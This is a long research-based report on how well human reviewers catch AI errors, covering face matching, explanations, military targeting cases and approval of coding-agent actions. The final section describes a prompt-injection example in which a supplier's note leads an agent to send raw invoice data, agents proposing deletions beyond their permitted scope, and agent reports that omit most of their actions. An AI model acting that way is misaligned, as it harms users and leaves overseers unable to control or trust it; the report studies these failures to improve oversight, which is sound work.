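Kahn and colleagues plausibly suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. But the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become commonplace. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, though the adjustment accounts for that. Neither experiment could detect errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could correct an answer.

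The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes a European Commission experiment in which human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove the professionals' own biases. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

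Discrimination may be especially hard for a reviewer to catch. If a lending system rejects 60% of women and 40% of equally qualified men, each rejection of a woman can still look reasonable on its own. A loan officer who reads one file at a time would probably miss the pattern, which an analyst would easily see in a spreadsheet of a thousand decisions.

### Officials who check faces

Face matching provides some of the best evidence on officials at work, because researchers can know who is in each photograph. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person makes errors in 10–30% of judgments about unfamiliar faces. Passport officers do no better than students. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that officers accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photos when comparing photographs with people standing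 in front of them.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested passport officers on the output of the software they used every day. The Australian Passport Office compares each applicant's photo with a database of more than a million photos to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software returns the eight most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. In the test, half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant, and officers had 18 seconds for each list.

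| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and other members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Individual scores at the passport office ranged from 20% to 85%, but length of service made no difference. The examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, picked the wrong face less often than the officers but missed just as many true matches. White and colleagues estimate that human error cuts the accuracy of the whole system to about half the software's accuracy in benchmark tests.

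The software itself causes part of the difficulty, because it searches a million faces for the eight that most resemble the applicant. The wrong candidates are therefore among the faces in the country that are hardest to tell apart from the applicant's. The port's officers have a similar problem, because the 1,000 innocent consignments in their queue are the ones the model rates as most like smuggling. Better software could leave reviewers with fewer but harder cases.

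Reviewers can also make errors by rejecting good advice. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the result from a face-recognition system, and answered again. The system was right about every pair, and the researchers had truthfully told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants improved with its help, but none of them got every pair right, even though the system had. The researchers asked some participants how much they trusted AI and found no clear relation between that trust and how much the system helped them.

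These findings are compatible with automation bias. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which a fictitious algorithm labelled 20% of pairs of faces wrongly, and people tended to follow its labels even after being told to ignore them. A reviewer can follow the machine too often when it is wrong and too rarely when it is right. In signal detection terms, such a reviewer is poor at telling good advice from bad, and changing their threshold for accepting advice would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

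### When real problems are rare

Researchers usually include a real problem in half of the cases in a laboratory test, because that gives them plenty of data. Security staff may wait weeks to see a real problem. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

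People also miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about 25% of mismatched photographs when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Half of the pairs in the passport officers' test were mismatches, while one estimate of actual passport fraud is 1 in 400 applications. The officers could therefore miss a considerably larger share of mismatches at work than they did in the test.

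In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly changes the threshold and has little effect on ability. Up to a point this is sensible. To make as few errors as possible in total, a reviewer should uphold a flag only if the evidence is at least

(1 − π) / π

times as likely to come from a real problem as from an innocent case, where π is the share of real problems among the cases under review. For the port's flags this ratio is 1,000 to 40, or 25. But the calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 25 times as costly, the required ratio falls to 1. A reviewer whose threshold drifts upwards over months of false alarms is behaving as if misses were cheap, whatever the agency thinks.

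Showing reviewers a system's similarity score instead of only its verdict can offset some of this drift. In the London experiment, half of the participants saw only "match" or "mismatch", and half saw a score from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 counted as a match. Both groups were equally good at telling pairs apart, but those who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match", which is the more dangerous bias at a border. A separate group working without the system leaned about as far as the verdict group, so the rarity of mismatches probably caused most of the lean and the scores reduced it.

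The scores also helped people decide when to rely on the system. Participants who could see them changed their minds less on borderline pairs, while those who saw only verdicts changed their minds as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones. A port that shows its officers a red flag without the score withholds information they could use.

### When a pair does worse than one of its members

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments to test whether a person and a machine correct each other's mistakes, as agencies often assume. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone.

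Whether combining people with an AI improved accuracy depended heavily on which was better alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, while people with the AI reached 90%. In another, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to rely on it.

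Agencies are most likely to adopt a system when it is more accurate than their staff, which is also when the average reviewer makes its decisions worse. The losses appeared mainly in tasks where people chose between options, as they do in most reviews. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

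Human review can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve average accuracy. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that even very accurate face-recognition software sometimes matches two people of different sexes or races, a mistake that an officer would spot immediately. If such errors lead to wrongful arrests, an agency might reasonably accept a few more ordinary mistakes in order to prevent them.

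The same work suggests that a system could send people only its low-confidence cases. This should help with routine errors, which cluster near the cut-off between "match" and "mismatch". But a system can also make absurd errors with high confidence, and nobody would review those cases. An agency using this arrangement would still need to check a sample of the high-confidence decisions.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

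Explanations can make reviewers more willing to agree with a machine without making them better at spotting its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People working with the AI were no more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only its recommendations.

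Language models have made the question more urgent because they can argue fluently for almost any conclusion. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income exceeded a certain level. Everyone saw a description of the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and got feedback after every one.

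None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People agreed with the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction, but much of the extra agreement came when the AI was wrong. With the prediction alone, participants were fairly good at sensing which answers to reject. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. About 30% of participants beat the AI's accuracy when they saw only its prediction, compared with about 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive explanation, though this difference could be due to chance.

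The analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, and the participants were not professionals. The result is still a warning for the port, whose language model can write a convincing paragraph about any container it recommends for inspection. An officer who reads that paragraph may uphold more of the real flags and more of the false ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

Other experiments have found that explanations can help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by checking it. They tested this in five studies in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, because people could check the answer without them. In hard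 mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation highlighted the AI's route. Explanations that took more effort to use helped less. Paying people more for correct answers also made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

Highlighting a route through a maze helps reviewers catch errors because following a line is much easier than solving the maze, and a route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere. Few of the explanations that agencies use are this easy to check. If an officer is told that a container's shipping route added 0.40 to its risk score, the officer can't check that number against anything in the file. If the system instead points out that the exporter declared 12 tonnes and the port's scale recorded 15, the officer can check both documents in a minute.

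The difference in how much effort checking takes probably explains much of the conflict in the evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Explanations and other interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so there is little evidence about trained officers. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

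### Judging before seeing the answer

Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has given one can preserve the reviewer's independence. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and two others, in which participants had to wait for the AI's recommendation or request it. Participants in these groups accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who received a recommendation and an explanation immediately. However, they tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

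A first judgment gives the agency a record of what the reviewer would have decided alone. A supervisor can then measure how often officers change correct answers after seeing the machine's. But the procedure does not make the first judgment fully independent. Participants in the London experiment judged each pair before seeing the system's answer to it, yet in the group that saw only verdicts, these first judgments quickly drifted towards "match" during the session. These participants may have learned from the system's earlier answers, or from the photographs themselves, that most pairs matched.

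The port would also find it hard to hide the model's answer from its officers, because they receive only the consignments that the model has flagged. It would have to mix in consignments that the model cleared. An extra 1,000 of these would take about 83 hours to review at five minutes each, and would probably include none of the 10 the model missed. Their main value would be that officers could no longer assume the model had flagged every file in the queue.

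### Showing evidence instead of argument

If people accept arguments too readily, the system could show them the underlying documents. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence* (2026) with 208 people who used an AI to check factual claims. Each participant saw eight claims with the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, or of why the AI was uncertain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

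Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to rely on explanations rather than the evidence. This is slightly worrying because the people who trust a system most have the greatest need for a check on it.

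Easy access to the source documents matters. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the verdict, and cite earlier work in which people clicked on links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. An officer with a long queue will be even less likely to log in to a second database to look for a shipping record.

People may find information useful even when it doesn't make them more accurate, and evidence can mislead too. A system that chooses which documents to display can build a one-sided case from genuine ones. Warren and colleagues discuss one remedy, in which the system presents evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. At the port, the officer would see the shipper's ten years of clean inspections alongside the odd weight. Documents also have an advantage over a reasoning trace, because an officer can compare two weights without knowing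 whether the discrepancy affected the model's recommendation.

### Planting known errors

None of these designs measures how many errors an agency's own reviewers catch. An agency can measure this by inserting cases to which it already knows the answer. Airports have done this for more than twenty years with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the officer reports the item, the software displays a message that it was fictional and removes it from the image, but the officer must still screen the real bag, which could contain a genuine threat. If the officer clears the bag, a message shows that the officer missed the item. The system records both results, so supervisors can calculate how often each officer detects a projected threat.

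White and colleagues propose something similar for passport offices, which could insert known matches into the lists that officers check each day. The port could add records of past seizures to its queue, along with files on innocent consignments that have been given a false flag. The false flags would quickly expose excessive deference, because out of 20, the careful officer would uphold about one and the deferential officer about 12.

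It would take much longer to tell the two officers apart using past seizures, because they uphold real flags at similar rates, 90% and 97.5%. With 40 planted seizures, the expected difference is three files, which could easily be luck. With 400, the margin of error on the careful officer's rate would be about 3 percentage points, so the difference would be clear. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger similarly recommended in 2005 that airports combine many results before judging an individual officer, and use a large library of images that represents the items officers need to find.

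Planted cases also make real problems seem less rare. If the port added 100 past seizures to its 1,040 flags, the share of contraband in the queue would rise from 3.8% to 12.3%. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. But officers who expect more contraband may also send more innocent containers for inspection, so the port would have to watch for that.

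One weakness of the method is that officers may learn to recognise the planted cases, for instance because a projected gun has unusually sharp edges or a recycled file has an old date. Another is that good results show only that officers catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and pat-downs, whereas projected images test only how well officers read X-rays of bags.

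Planted errors are harder to design when a system produces text instead of a flag. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, so a reviewer has to do more than accept or reject a single answer. To test analysts on AI summaries of intercepted messages, an intelligence agency would have to make specific changes, such as altering a date, removing a "not" or leaving out the one message that contradicts the rest. It could then record which changes each analyst noticed. The missing message would probably be the hardest to notice, because the analyst would have to check the original messages to find it.

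## Human approval in military operations

Armed forces publish very little about how many of a machine's errors their reviewers catch, so the public evidence on human approval in war comes mostly from operations that went wrong. Official inquiries examined two shootdowns by Patriot missile batteries in 2003. Accounts of three more recent cases rely heavily on anonymous sources: Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza, an American strike on an Iranian school, and a false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. In each case, it matters what the machine supplied, what people could see without it, how long they had to decide, where the error lay and what might have caught it.

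### Aircraft that looked like missiles

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in flight, and its software classifies each one, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a missile battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore thought they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004. They fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

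Besides the classification, the crew had one other source of information, an electronic challenge that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

The board traced the error partly to the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than Iraq's arsenal required. It also found that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

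On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the software reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but had not decided to fire. The system was set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the human step that remained in the procedure no longer controlled the launch.

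The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where many friendly aircraft were flying. It recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, warned in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

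### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

Early in the war, according to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why it had chosen each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

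Checking the target's sex uses information from outside the rating, and it would catch a case in which a militant's wife was using his phone, but not one in which he had given it to his brother. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and most of them could have passed this check.

The 90% figure is uncertain. The officers said that the threshold for marking someone varied, and a lower threshold would normally include more people who were not militants. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant, which the officers said was not always clear.

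The Israeli military disputed the account in a statement that the *Guardian* published. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives.

In both accounts, software compiled intelligence about individuals and a person had to approve each target. They differ on whether that person looked at anything else. Some officers could have spent 20 seconds on each name even if the written rule is exactly as the military describes it, so quoting the rule doesn't settle the disagreement. Logs of which files analysts opened, and for how long, would be much better evidence.

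### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab. Counts of the dead differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the number at 175 or more, most of them children.

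The UN mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Two American officials told reporters in March that a preliminary military inquiry had also found the United States responsible. But in July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. Egypt Independent reports that a general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, had submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and that Central Command had kept it. The Pentagon had not published it by late October.

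According to one account, the cause was outdated records. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in an intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

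*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the site would have been on a list people had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. Albergotti argues that software comparing images, or a simple internet search, could have prevented the strike.

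The other explanation is the speed of AI-assisted targeting. The American military plans strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the sites Maven recommended for the first day included the school. They said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

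The two accounts can be reconciled. Maven may have recommended the school because the records still listed it as a military site. If the 2019 note had reached the database, the software's speed would probably have done no harm in this case. Planners might still have chosen the site without Maven, because they would have used the same records, which several slower reviews had not corrected.

The best-supported facts are that an American strike hit the school and that American records still described it as military, although the evidence about the records comes from unnamed people. Public evidence doesn't establish whether Maven's recommendation changed the decision, or how long anyone spent on this site. Press reports differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault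 in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude does not directly create targets. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human process.

### Optional target vetting

Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. A separate, optional process called target vetting checks whether the intelligence about a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

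Vetting matters because the other reviewers can do their jobs properly and still approve a target that has been wrongly described. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list and, according to the experts Albergotti consulted, would have removed a site identified as a school, but a lawyer who reads "naval facility" has no reason to object. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but without newer images to compare with the old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the description.

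The military did have ways to obtain that evidence. Oman Observer reports that officers are expected to use material from the agency that handles satellite imagery to update and verify old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets displayed alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the software flagged the weakness that led to the strike, and people failed to act on the alerts.

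The number of targets helps to explain the pressure. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* says planners had reportedly added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists in the preceding weeks. But planners can vet fixed sites before a war starts, so the checks didn't have to be as fast as the strikes. If vetting took two hours per site, 50 analysts could vet 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week.

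Human Rights Watch (2026) rejects the idea that the strike was a "blameless mistake", because the laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions. The 2019 note, the satellite images and the business listings suggest that a better check was feasible.

According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. This would add a source that the target database lacks. But if CNN's sources are right about the ignored alerts, another alert would help only if the software held the target back until somebody had resolved the alert. The Pentagon has since announced a programme for AI agents, but no specific change to Maven in response to the strike appears to be public.

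### A chatbot's guess in an official format

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four sources.

Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report.

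The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who reads an answer in a chat window knows it came from a chatbot, but one who reads a standard report will assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. Everyone who approved part of the operation because of that report was relying on the same AI-generated guess, so additional approvals would have added no evidence that it was right.

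The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report and its underlying intelligence only just before the operation was due to begin. They found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

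One source called the report "entirely false", although CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The officials could stop without knowing the cargo, because the intelligence did not support the claim. Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons, would have been little help, since an analyst's chatbot is not a weapon. CNN also reported that military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

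### What an approval adds

| Case | Evidence apart from the machine's output | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | An unanswered identification signal, but no wider air picture | About a minute | The crew fired |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | The target's sex | About 20 seconds taken | Most kinds of error could pass |
| Minab | A 2019 note, newer images and public listings, apparently unused | Unknown, possibly weeks | A strike hit the school |
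| Chinese ship | The intelligence behind the report | Until just before boarding | Officials stopped the operation |

The ship is the only one of these cases in which people are known to have compared the machine's conclusion with the material behind it, and the only one in which they caught the error. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, explains why this comparison matters so much:

odds after approval = odds before approval × (share of correct outputs approved ÷ share of wrong outputs approved)

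For the careful officer at the port, the ratio is 18 (90% ÷ 5%), so each approval multiplies the odds of contraband by 18. If that officer could see only a red light beside each container's number, correct and false flags would look identical, and the officer would approve equal shares of both on average. The ratio would then be 1, and an approval would add no evidence, however conscientious the officer was.

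The second source can be the reviewer's own knowledge. A Patriot crew who knew which anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to have could have doubted the classification without any extra equipment. But reviewers who have a second source and enough time to consult it may still not use it, as the ignored alerts and the experiments on automation bias suggest.

A commander's approval can also be useful for more than checking facts. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) describes how British targeting doctrine separates the roles of the legal adviser, who considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser, who considers whether they should. An officer with no new information about the Chinese ship could still have asked whether boarding it was worth a confrontation with China. The answer would have depended partly on how likely the ship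 was to be carrying nuclear cargo, and the report made that seem far more certain than it was.

Summers argues that Western militaries can't keep their present standard of oversight if targeting moves at machine speed, and should agree now on which judgments to leave to humans. That seems right for missile defence, where waiting can be fatal. It is less convincing for the other cases, because commanders could have allowed more time. The school was a fixed site, a cargo ship moves slowly, and the officers described no need to approve Lavender's names within 20 seconds.

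### No error rate from four cases

These cases became public because something went badly or nearly did, so they can't show how often human approval fails. The Patriot error rate also depends on what is counted. According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so the two friendly aircraft they shot down were 18% of their 11 targets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one flight in 20,000. Neither rate measures how well the crews caught false classifications, because nobody published how many they rejected.

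For the recent cases, even these totals are missing or incomplete. O'Connor reports that the Iran campaign struck 13,000 targets in its first month. One known error among 13,000 would be a very low rate, but Minab drew attention because so many children died, and a missile that destroyed an empty warehouse by mistake might never make the news. Errors that reviewers caught but nobody made public are missing too, and the ship would probably have been among them if nobody had talked to CNN.

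The cases also don't show whether AI made targeting better or worse, since people working without it make mistakes too. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that no evidence supports the claim that Maven's AI reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that the AI made targeting worse, because it could also come from more strikes or from fighting in more crowded places.

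Anonymous sources add further uncertainty because they may know only part of a decision, or want to shift blame towards the software or away from it. In September 2026, three senior Democratic senators asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate both Minab and the ship. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

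A military could estimate its error rate by drawing a random sample of approved targets, including ones that attracted no complaints, and asking analysts with newer images and no stake in the original decision to recheck them. But Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that months after the Minab strike, commanders still hadn't ordered the standard intelligence review that follows the first two stages of damage assessment, even though those stages had pointed to American responsibility within a week.

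## Approving the actions of autonomous agents

An AI agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day, and each request covers only the next step of a longer job, whereas an officer who approves an airstrike makes one decision, however poor the information. Most public evidence on how people handle these requests comes from software developers who use coding agents, because security agencies publish very little. Developers can test an agent's work and often undo its mistakes, so their habits may not carry over to a border agency or a cyber-defence team.

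### One request from start to finish

Suppose the port's agent can now change customs records as well as read them. An officer types "clear last month's old inspection holds", which stop containers from leaving the port. The officer means the team's own holds, but the system also contains holds that the police placed on containers they are watching, and the officer hasn't mentioned those.

Omissions like this are common. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents routine jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and 132 of these broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agents' tool outputs. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and it proposed deleting files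 that belonged to someone else.

The port's agent turns the instruction into a command that runs release_holds.py, a script the agent has just written. Software then determines whether the command needs the officer's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this step in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fixed rules let the agent read files, search them and edit those inside the project without approval. Other actions go to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each one. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person to step in.

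Permission rules usually match a command's form, not its effect. A user who tells Claude Code never to ask before running Python programs has allowed almost anything a Python program can do. By June 2026, about 43% of active command-line users had written rules roughly this broad, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode ignores such rules, but they still apply when users approve actions manually.

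If the request does reach the officer, the prompt may show only "run release_holds.py", and the list of police holds is inside the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a database command that did what the user had requested but also deleted three tables. Its remedy is to run the command in an isolated environment first and report the effects, which in this case included the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

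Once it has approval, the agent carries on and eventually reports, "Cleared last month's old holds." *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing reports with activity logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. A report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. These omissions aren't dishonest in themselves, since any useful summary leaves out routine steps. But reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction, so the officer can't count on a fuller account when something has gone wrong.

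### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Even an officer who understands every request may miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the raw rows.

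Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
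| The details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers who saw more information rejected more requests of both kinds, but they also got better at telling the two apart. Pooling each group's answers gives a d′, which measures this ability, of about 1.3 for the first screen and 1.8 for the last. Most of the gain came from the extra information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers using either of these screens let through 7 of 30.

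With the best screen, people still approved a quarter of the forbidden actions, in a test where half the requests were forbidden. Forbidden requests would be much rarer at work, and people are more likely to miss what they rarely see. Requests also take about twice as long to review on the better screens as on the first. At 33 seconds each, 400 requests would take 3 hours and 40 minutes.

### How people answer

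Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so this high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 2 requests in 400 are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%.

To find out whether people notice harmful actions when asked to approve them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

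This decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. Some of the drop may have another cause, such as the fastest clickers getting through the most prompts. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. But 17% is very low for reviewers who have barely started, so fatigue can explain only part of the failure.

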